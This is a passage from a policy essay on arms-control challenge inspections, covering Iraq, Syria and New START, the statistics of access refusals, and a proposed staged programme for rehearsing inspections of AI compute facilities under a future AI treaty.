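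The stand-off ended after four days. The White House chronology credits a Security Council statement that threatened enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* adds that the soldiers withdrew once the team's leader, David Kay, and Iraqi officials signed an agreement on how to inventory the material. The inspectors would also give Iraq photocopies of the documents and duplicates of their videocassettes. The threat was probably decisive, but the inventory let Iraq back down without appearing to surrender everything.

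Iraq had accused Kay and the nearly 30 other Americans on the team of working for the CIA, and the Security Council rejected the charge. But Iraq's worry about secrecy was partly justified, because during the first two days in the car park, inspectors described the contents of some disputed documents to the State Department by satellite telephone. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991) reported that UN officials in New York ordered them to stop when they found out. A host can therefore be hiding a weapons programme and still be right that the inspectors are passing information to a rival.

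Later in the decade the Security Council responded less firmly. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the Council had become complacent by early 1997 and that Iraq obstructed inspectors more as a result. The timing fits, but Iraq may also have resisted more because inspectors were asking about things it particularly wanted to protect.

### Two weeks in Douma

The OPCW's 2018 mission to the Syrian town of Douma investigated a reported chemical attack and was not a challenge inspection, but it shows how security concerns can delay inspectors even when a government has agreed to receive them. The attack on 7 April killed about 43 people, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW team reached Damascus on 14 April, the day of the American, French and British air strikes. Syrian and Russian officials told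 the team that they still had to resolve some security problems before it could enter Douma.

The danger was at least partly real. On 17 April somebody shot at a UN security team checking whether the inspectors could enter safely. The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. In January 2023 its investigators found reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force. Syria and Russia disputed this conclusion. The delay did not prevent a finding, but it gave people time to disturb the scene and both sides more to argue about.

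Syria had given a similar reason for delay a year earlier. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW told the government that it would inspect the Barzah research centre ten days later. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement, citing security concerns, and it did not admit inspectors until 25 February. The inspectors saw nothing inconsistent with the treaty, but they did not see every area, and Syria had had more than five weeks to prepare the site.

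### Russia and New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume them, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions and flight restrictions prevented its inspectors from travelling to the United States on equal terms.

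The US State Department rejected that argument and reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating its duty to admit inspectors. It did not conclude that Russia had gone far above the treaty's weapons limits. The following month Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to those limits. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Russia's refusal probably had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with hidden warheads. It is a closer precedent than Iraq for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because neither side could appeal to a stronger authority. The United States could only retaliate by withholding its own data and access, which gave Russia less information about American forces but did not give the United States any more about Russian ones.

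The exercises reproduced the arguments in these cases better than they reproduced the pressure. Maridia's representatives objected and delayed, but they did not surround the inspectors with soldiers or abandon the treaty because of a war elsewhere. Their dispute over the quarry also had to end in time for the inspectors to use their equipment, while Russia could wait.

### What does a refusal prove?

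A refusal is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty hosts refuse more often than innocent ones. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 hosts and 50 of them, or 5%, are cheating. Innocent hosts refuse a particular request 30% of the time, and guilty ones refuse it 90% of the time. Then 285 innocent hosts and 45 guilty ones refuse, so the chance that a refusing host is guilty is:

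P(guilty, given a refusal) = 45 / (45 + 285) ≈ 14%

The refusal almost triples the chance that the host is guilty, but the host is still probably innocent. Inspectors learn more when a host agrees. Only five guilty hosts agree, compared with 665 innocent ones, so the chance of guilt falls from 5% to 0.7%. These figures apply when inspectors know only whether the host agreed. If they then look around and find nothing, they can be more confident that the host is innocent, provided it has not cleaned up first.

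The 30% figure depends heavily on the rules. An innocent host may refuse because it does not know how to protect its secrets or fears setting a precedent. It has fewer reasons to refuse if a treaty specifies in advance what inspectors may ask for and what the host may cover. The next table shows the effect of fewer innocent refusals if guilty hosts still refuse 90% of the time.

| Innocent hosts that refuse | Chance that a refusing host is guilty |
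|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 3% | 61% |
| 1% | 83% |

Clear rules might also persuade some guilty hosts to let inspectors in. If only 60% of guilty hosts refused, along with 3% of innocent ones, a refusal would still raise the chance of guilt to 51%. The guilty hosts that agreed would risk inspectors finding something.

Rehearsing access to its own secret sites also makes it easier for a government to agree to an inspection, and harder for it to claim that access is impossible. After Britain had opened a nuclear weapons store to inspectors looking for chemical weapons, a British refusal to open an ordinary ammunition depot would have looked much more suspicious.

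Rules can also make a refusal less informative. An innocent government might close off the four square kilometres that Mackby mentioned simply because the test-ban treaty lets it. It might also wait the full 108 hours under the chemical treaty for the same reason. Negotiators who want refusals to be informative should grant few rights to refuse, and require the host to offer an alternative whenever it uses one.

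That duty helps inspectors distinguish between hosts. Suppose that, among the hosts that refused, 10% of the innocent ones and 70% of the guilty ones also reject every alternative. That would leave about 29 innocent hosts and 32 guilty ones, raising the chance of guilt from 14% to just over half. A second refusal for the same reason would add much less evidence of guilt. An operator with a policy against visitors in its server rooms will refuse access to every one of them, so counting each refusal as new evidence would greatly exaggerate the case against it.

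Iraq shows how a long record of obstruction can mislead. It kept obstructing inspectors through the 1990s, and many governments took this as a sign that it still had chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. Governments had good reason to be suspicious because Iraq had lied before. But Iraq had other motives for obstructing inspectors, including fear for the regime's security and a wish to keep Iran unsure whether it had such weapons.

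### Landlords, cloud companies and customers

At a military depot, the commander can order staff to open a building, but at a compute facility, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips to train a model. Any of these companies could refuse access even if the host government wants to cooperate.

In the United States, if a private owner refuses entry, the government needs a criminal warrant that states where inspectors want to go and why. Tucker's experts noted that a site with three unwilling owners would require three warrants. The chemical treaty allows for such constitutional limits. Most other countries that had passed laws to carry out the treaty did not require a magistrate to issue a warrant.

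Warrants would be hard to get within the 24-hour deadline in the 2025 draft AI treaty. Officials might spend much of that time finding out who controls which racks. They might also struggle to name the place to search if somebody is suspected of using a few of the 1,000 racks in a hall. A court's delay would then not indicate whether the operator was guilty.

Governments can settle much of this before any dispute. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has rules for chemical challenge inspections of private facilities. If another country asks the United States to clarify a suspicion, a company that receives a written request from BIS must supply the relevant information within five working days. An AI law could go further and make consent to inspection a condition of buying or operating large numbers of chips. Operators would then know their duties in advance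 and have less excuse for refusing. Lawmakers would first need to determine whether American courts would accept such advance consent in place of a warrant.

Cloud customers create another difficulty. An operator may truthfully say that it cannot show inspectors what a customer was doing, because the customer encrypted the data or the contract forbids the operator to look. The operator should still be able to show how many chips the customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. If those facts rule out a large training run, inspectors do not need to see the customer's data. Otherwise, they have to question the customer, who may be in a country that has not joined the treaty. The treaty could avoid this problem by making the state where the chips are responsible for obtaining an answer, and by requiring operators to put inspection terms in their contracts.

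### A host that can act from elsewhere

The Federal Republic of Germany's practice inspectors closed the gates of the ammunition depot they inspected. Doing the same at a compute facility would not block the most important form of access, because authorised staff can control the computers from another building or another country.

Remote control also makes obstruction harder to recognise. A guard who blocks a door is visibly refusing access, but when a system becomes unavailable during an inspection, inspectors may not know whether somebody disabled it or it failed. Large facilities have genuine failures every day. The host can also blame a security system that automatically locks out unfamiliar users.

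Inspectors could reduce the ambiguity by asking at the opening briefing who can change the systems from outside. Both sides could then agree which changes should wait until the inspection ends, and have a device outside the host's control record the rest. The host would need an exception for emergencies, such as a cyberattack or a hospital losing service. A rule could require the host to explain any unexpected loss of access within a few hours, with supporting records. Inspectors would report an unexplained loss as a failure to provide access, without claiming to know the motive. They would then not have to prove sabotage, but an honest operator with poor records could also get a bad report.

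### When the security objection is true

A rival government would badly want an AI company's model weights, so perhaps 60% of innocent hosts would refuse to show them to inspectors. On the earlier assumptions, a refusal would then raise the probability that the host is guilty only from 5% to about 7%, which would hardly help the Council. But if just 3% of innocent hosts would refuse a count of their chips, a refusal would raise that probability from 5% to 61%.

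Inspectors should therefore start with requests that an innocent host has little reason to refuse. A chip count or a power reading taken outside the server hall reveals much less than a look at the model weights. If the host refuses these requests, inspectors should report the refusal prominently. If the host agrees but the results leave a specific doubt, inspectors have a stronger case for requesting more sensitive evidence, ideally through an information barrier.

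How the inspectorate handles information also affects how much a refusal means. The calls from the Baghdad car park gave Iraq a truthful complaint that it could use against later requests. An AI inspectorate with American and Chinese staff would face the same complaint as soon as either group told its own government what it had seen. The inspectorate could restrict inspectors to communication channels it controls and let the host confirm that no other equipment is transmitting. Inspectors could still repeat at home what they remembered, so the strongest protection is for them to learn only the secrets they need to answer the inspection's question.

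## How far can a rehearsal be trusted, and how should one for compute be designed?

A failed rehearsal usually proves more than a successful one. Inspectors who cannot seal a vehicle properly when the host is helping them are unlikely to do better when it is trying to cheat. Success with a helpful host does not show that they would succeed with a hostile one. Governments that rehearse inspections of compute facilities should therefore make the rehearsals hard enough that inspectors can fail, and count how often they do.

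### Friendly hosts and self-graded results

Most hosts in the exercises knew that inspectors were coming and had no violation to hide. In the mid-2010s, British and American staff held a practice challenge inspection at an English air base that the US Air Force uses. According to a photo caption from RAF Mildenhall, the base was "expected to demonstrate compliance", partly by suggesting places to inspect. If a site has no violation, inspectors who find nothing are right even if they searched carelessly.

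The teams were also small, usually about ten people, and both sides generally wanted the exercise to succeed. Governments judged the results of their own exercises. In Hansard (1999), a British defence minister described that June's simulated challenge inspection as the latest in a series of successful ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration called the 2006 visit to the Pantex weapons plant "an unqualified success". UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) tested ways to confirm that objects at a military site were not nuclear weapons. UNIDIR had helped design the procedures and concluded that the experiment had shown the approach to be viable.

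These are good reasons to doubt the successes, but they give little reason to doubt the faults that participants found. British organisers had not foreseen the effect of arguing over every door, Norwegian hosts had not expected to run short of escorts, and planners in Jordan had not anticipated the rodents. An organiser that grades itself has little reason to invent such problems, and a hostile host would only make them worse. Some faults, such as a shortened timetable, come from the exercise itself, so evaluators have to separate them from faults that a real inspection would share.

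### What six clean trials prove

Suppose that none of Britain's six practice inspections at government sites leaked a secret. Treat them as independent trials, each with the same chance of a leak, p. The chance of six clean results is then (1 − p)⁶. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only those leak rates that would produce six clean trials less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it leaves open is:

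p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

The same formula gives the limit for other numbers of trials.

| Clean trials in a row | Highest leak rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 39% limit is too low for the British programme because the two ammunition depots held nothing very sensitive. At most four trials put serious secrets at risk, and four clean trials are compatible with a leak rate of up to 53%. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every leak. If evaluators noticed only half of them, six apparently clean trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 79%.

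The British trials were not independent either. The same government ran them all, chose the sites and learned as it went, adopting random selective access partway through. That method was probably better than the earlier one, but fewer than six trials tested it. Organisers who change their method should restart their count of successful trials. Any weakness the British organisers overlooked could also have recurred at every site. The 39% figure therefore shows how little six successes can prove, and is not an estimate of how often British hosts would leak secrets.

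Real treaties have a similar problem. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but they had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Exercises can add to that evidence because organisers can stage as many cheating attempts as they like.

### Thirty-two fake weapons

American officials did this on a large scale in 1967. The Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn from watching the United States destroy nuclear weapons. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes how the organisers mixed 32 fakes with 40 real weapons and asked 26 inspectors, nearly all serving officers, to tell them apart.

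The organisers compared four levels of access and counted how many classified details each one exposed.

| What inspectors could do with the weapons | Classified details exposed during the whole test | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside | 34 | 48% |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 60 | 75% |
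| Also examine X-ray plates | 112 | 80% |

Moving from the lowest level of access to the next exposed seven more details and improved the inspectors' accuracy by 20 percentage points. The highest level exposed another 52 details and added only five points. Negotiators could use such figures to decide which kinds of access are useful enough to justify the secrets they expose. The organisers did not try to hide any details, so a real host would probably expose fewer.

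Accuracy alone can mislead, though. An inspector who called every item real would have been right 56% of the time, more often than the teams were at the lowest level. Organisers should therefore report both how often inspectors accept a fake and how often they reject a real weapon.

The organisers also tampered with samples or laboratory equipment in 187 tests of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors caught seven of these deceptions, or about 4%, mostly because equipment broke down or laboratory staff made mistakes. According to the official report, this was still a substantial risk for a cheat, and Cliff and colleagues calculate that inspectors would have about a 56% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. This calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, but a rigged instrument that works reliably could fool inspectors all 20 times. Three professional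 scientists who repeated some of the tests caught none of 12 deceptions.

### Rules for designing a trial

The rules and the staged programme below are the author's own synthesis, except where they name a source.

Small exercises should come before a full one, so that evaluators have something to compare it with. The CTBTO did this before its full exercise in Jordan. For compute, a small exercise might cover a single task, such as keeping a rack sealed while technicians replace a faulty server.

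Players should also swap roles, as Britain and Norway did in 2009. Engineers who run large clusters would make good practice inspectors because they know where someone could hide a computing job. Experienced inspectors should play hosts at least once to learn which requests are hard to meet. An adviser from an AI company should help the compute hosts decide what to withhold, so that they don't have to guess as the Norwegians did.

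A mock facility, like the one in Norway, lets both sides make mistakes without revealing real secrets. But the exercise doesn't test anything the players only simulate. In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a physicist did the job of the information barrier by hand. The organisers of a compute trial should publish a list of everything they simulated, so that nobody mistakes a simulated instrument for a working one.

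Someone who did not take part in the exercise should judge its result. VERTIC, a British verification charity, was the independent observer of the UK–Norway exercises. Its researchers, Cliff and colleagues, thought the 2009 inspectors could have only "some confidence" that staff had dismantled the warhead. They also thought the hosts' openness had contributed to the inspectors' more confident report. Both countries' foreign ministries were among VERTIC's funders, although an American foundation paid for that study. VERTIC's criticism was still more useful than another verdict of success, but evaluators of a compute trial should have fewer ties to the participants.

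Organisers should plant violations without telling the inspectors. At a 2005 measurement exercise in California, American and British scientists took readings from objects and learned what each one was only after agreeing whether its reading was consistent with a declaration, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. Compute inspectors should have the same three options, because a team that must answer yes or no will sometimes guess.

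Innocent cases are just as necessary, and the inspectors should not know how many there are. The NuDiVe exercise had only one case, so nobody can tell whether its inspectors, who had doubts, were suitably careful or would reject almost every honest host.

Finally, the organisers should publish a report while negotiators can still use it, as the United Kingdom did in 1990. But cheats might learn from a report on a compute trial which disguises work. Organisers could publish error rates and faults immediately, but withhold details of any successful disguise until inspectors have found a way to counter it.

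### A programme for compute

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes trial data centre audits as the last of five steps towards an international AI agency. Governments would first test advanced models, link their AI safety institutes, agree on common standards and monitor compliance remotely. Auditors would then visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Belfield regards such inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model inspection rules 13 years after its founding.

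Remote monitoring may well have to come before routine audits, but rehearsals can start before the monitoring is in place. The earliest rehearsals require no agency, special chips or commercial secrets, and engineers could use them to learn what the monitoring has to detect. Starting small also fits the nuclear precedent. Baker points out that inspectors covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities.

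The stages and thresholds in this table are the author's own, not Belfield's.

| Stage | Question tested | Measure of success | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Do the rules settle disputes when a host delays, refuses or loses records? | Few disputes that the rules cannot settle | Two new groups of players in a row find no further gaps |
| Mock cluster | Can inspectors tell forbidden training from permitted work, and how much access do they need? | Few planted runs missed, few innocent runs flagged and few decoy secrets learned | At most two misses in 61 planted runs and two false alarms in 61 innocent ones |
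| Government-owned data centre | Can a team check working hardware within 84 hours? | Planted changes found on time, with no unexplained gaps in custody | Inspectors find at least nine of ten planted changes and raise no false alarms |
| Commercial data centre | Can an operator protect its secrets at a bearable cost? | Few decoy secrets learned and few chip-hours lost | Two operators stay within limits agreed beforehand |
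| Joint exercise between rivals | Will each side accept the other's inspectors, equipment and findings? | Correct findings that both sides sign | Both governments accept the evaluators' report before real inspections begin |

#### Tabletop and mock cluster

A tabletop exercise is cheap, but its assumptions limit what it can test. *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn, 2017) describes a day when experts from an international partnership talked through dismantling a nuclear weapon. The experts assumed the host would cooperate fully and both sides had already approved the equipment. They still found gaps, including in how to handle inspection data, but could not learn what would happen if the host refused a request. The 2002 Washington workshop is a better model for compute because its fictional host obstructed the inspectors. A compute version should also let the host delete a log or cut off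 remote access.

The mock cluster is the place to repeat the test many times. Sixty-four H100 chips would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price, or less to rent. A control team would run 61 forbidden jobs and 61 permitted ones in random order, disguising some of the forbidden ones. A job would count as forbidden if it broke a scaled-down limit, because so few chips would take about a year to reach the level that the 2025 draft treaty bans. At half a day per job, the test would take about two months.

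If inspectors made no more than two errors of each kind, the organisers could be 95% confident that each error rate was below 10%. Allowing no errors would give the same assurance with only 29 jobs of each kind, but it would reject many good methods. A method that was right 98% of the time would pass this shorter test only 31% of the time, compared with about 77% for the longer test that allows two errors of each kind. The organisers must fix the number of jobs and permitted errors in advance, or they could stop testing when the results looked good.

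These limits apply only to the kinds of cheating that the control team thought of. The deceptions in the 1967 test were fairly unsophisticated, according to its official report. A new control team should therefore take over for each round. The organisers should also repeat the rehearsal at several levels of access, from a power meter alone to full records of each job, and count the secrets exposed at each level, as the Americans did.

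#### Real data centres

Trials at real data centres add scale, breakdowns and busy technicians, but organisers can run far fewer of them. Even if inspectors found nine of ten planted changes, such as a missing server or an undeclared cable, their true success rate could be as low as 61%. Organisers should therefore use this stage mainly to look for faults that a mock cluster cannot reproduce. The government could begin at a site with no classified work and later move to a sensitive one, as Britain moved from ammunition depots to nuclear weapons sites.

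At a commercial site, the operator could plant decoy secrets, such as an invented customer's name on a rack or a made-up training method in a document. Staff would protect these as they would real ones. Evaluators would then question the inspectors and read their notes to count the decoys they had learned. In 1967, inspectors recorded only 56% of the classified details in front of them, partly because they lacked the training to recognise the rest. At least one inspector should therefore be an AI engineer assigned to look for secrets. Planting 50 decoys would allow evaluators to estimate from a single visit what share of secrets leaked, as well as whether any did.

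#### Rivals

A rehearsal among allies cannot show whether rivals would accept each other's equipment and findings. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and an allied agency could complete the first four stages without testing this. American and Chinese teams should inspect each other's mock clusters before either enters a working data centre. Each side should also be free to plant violations on its own cluster, while neutral evaluators keep a sealed record of what it did.

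Rivals have managed a joint trial before. In July 1989, American scientists placed a radiation detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a nuclear warhead on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. In about 20 minutes they recorded signs of uranium and plutonium. According to Cliff and colleagues, this was the first time foreign scientists had measured radiation from an operational nuclear warhead. The Americans came as private individuals, and their government had discouraged them from going.

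The Soviet Union had arranged the visit to show that inspectors could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The measurements worked, but the two governments left those missiles out of their 1991 arms treaty and never repeated the experiment.
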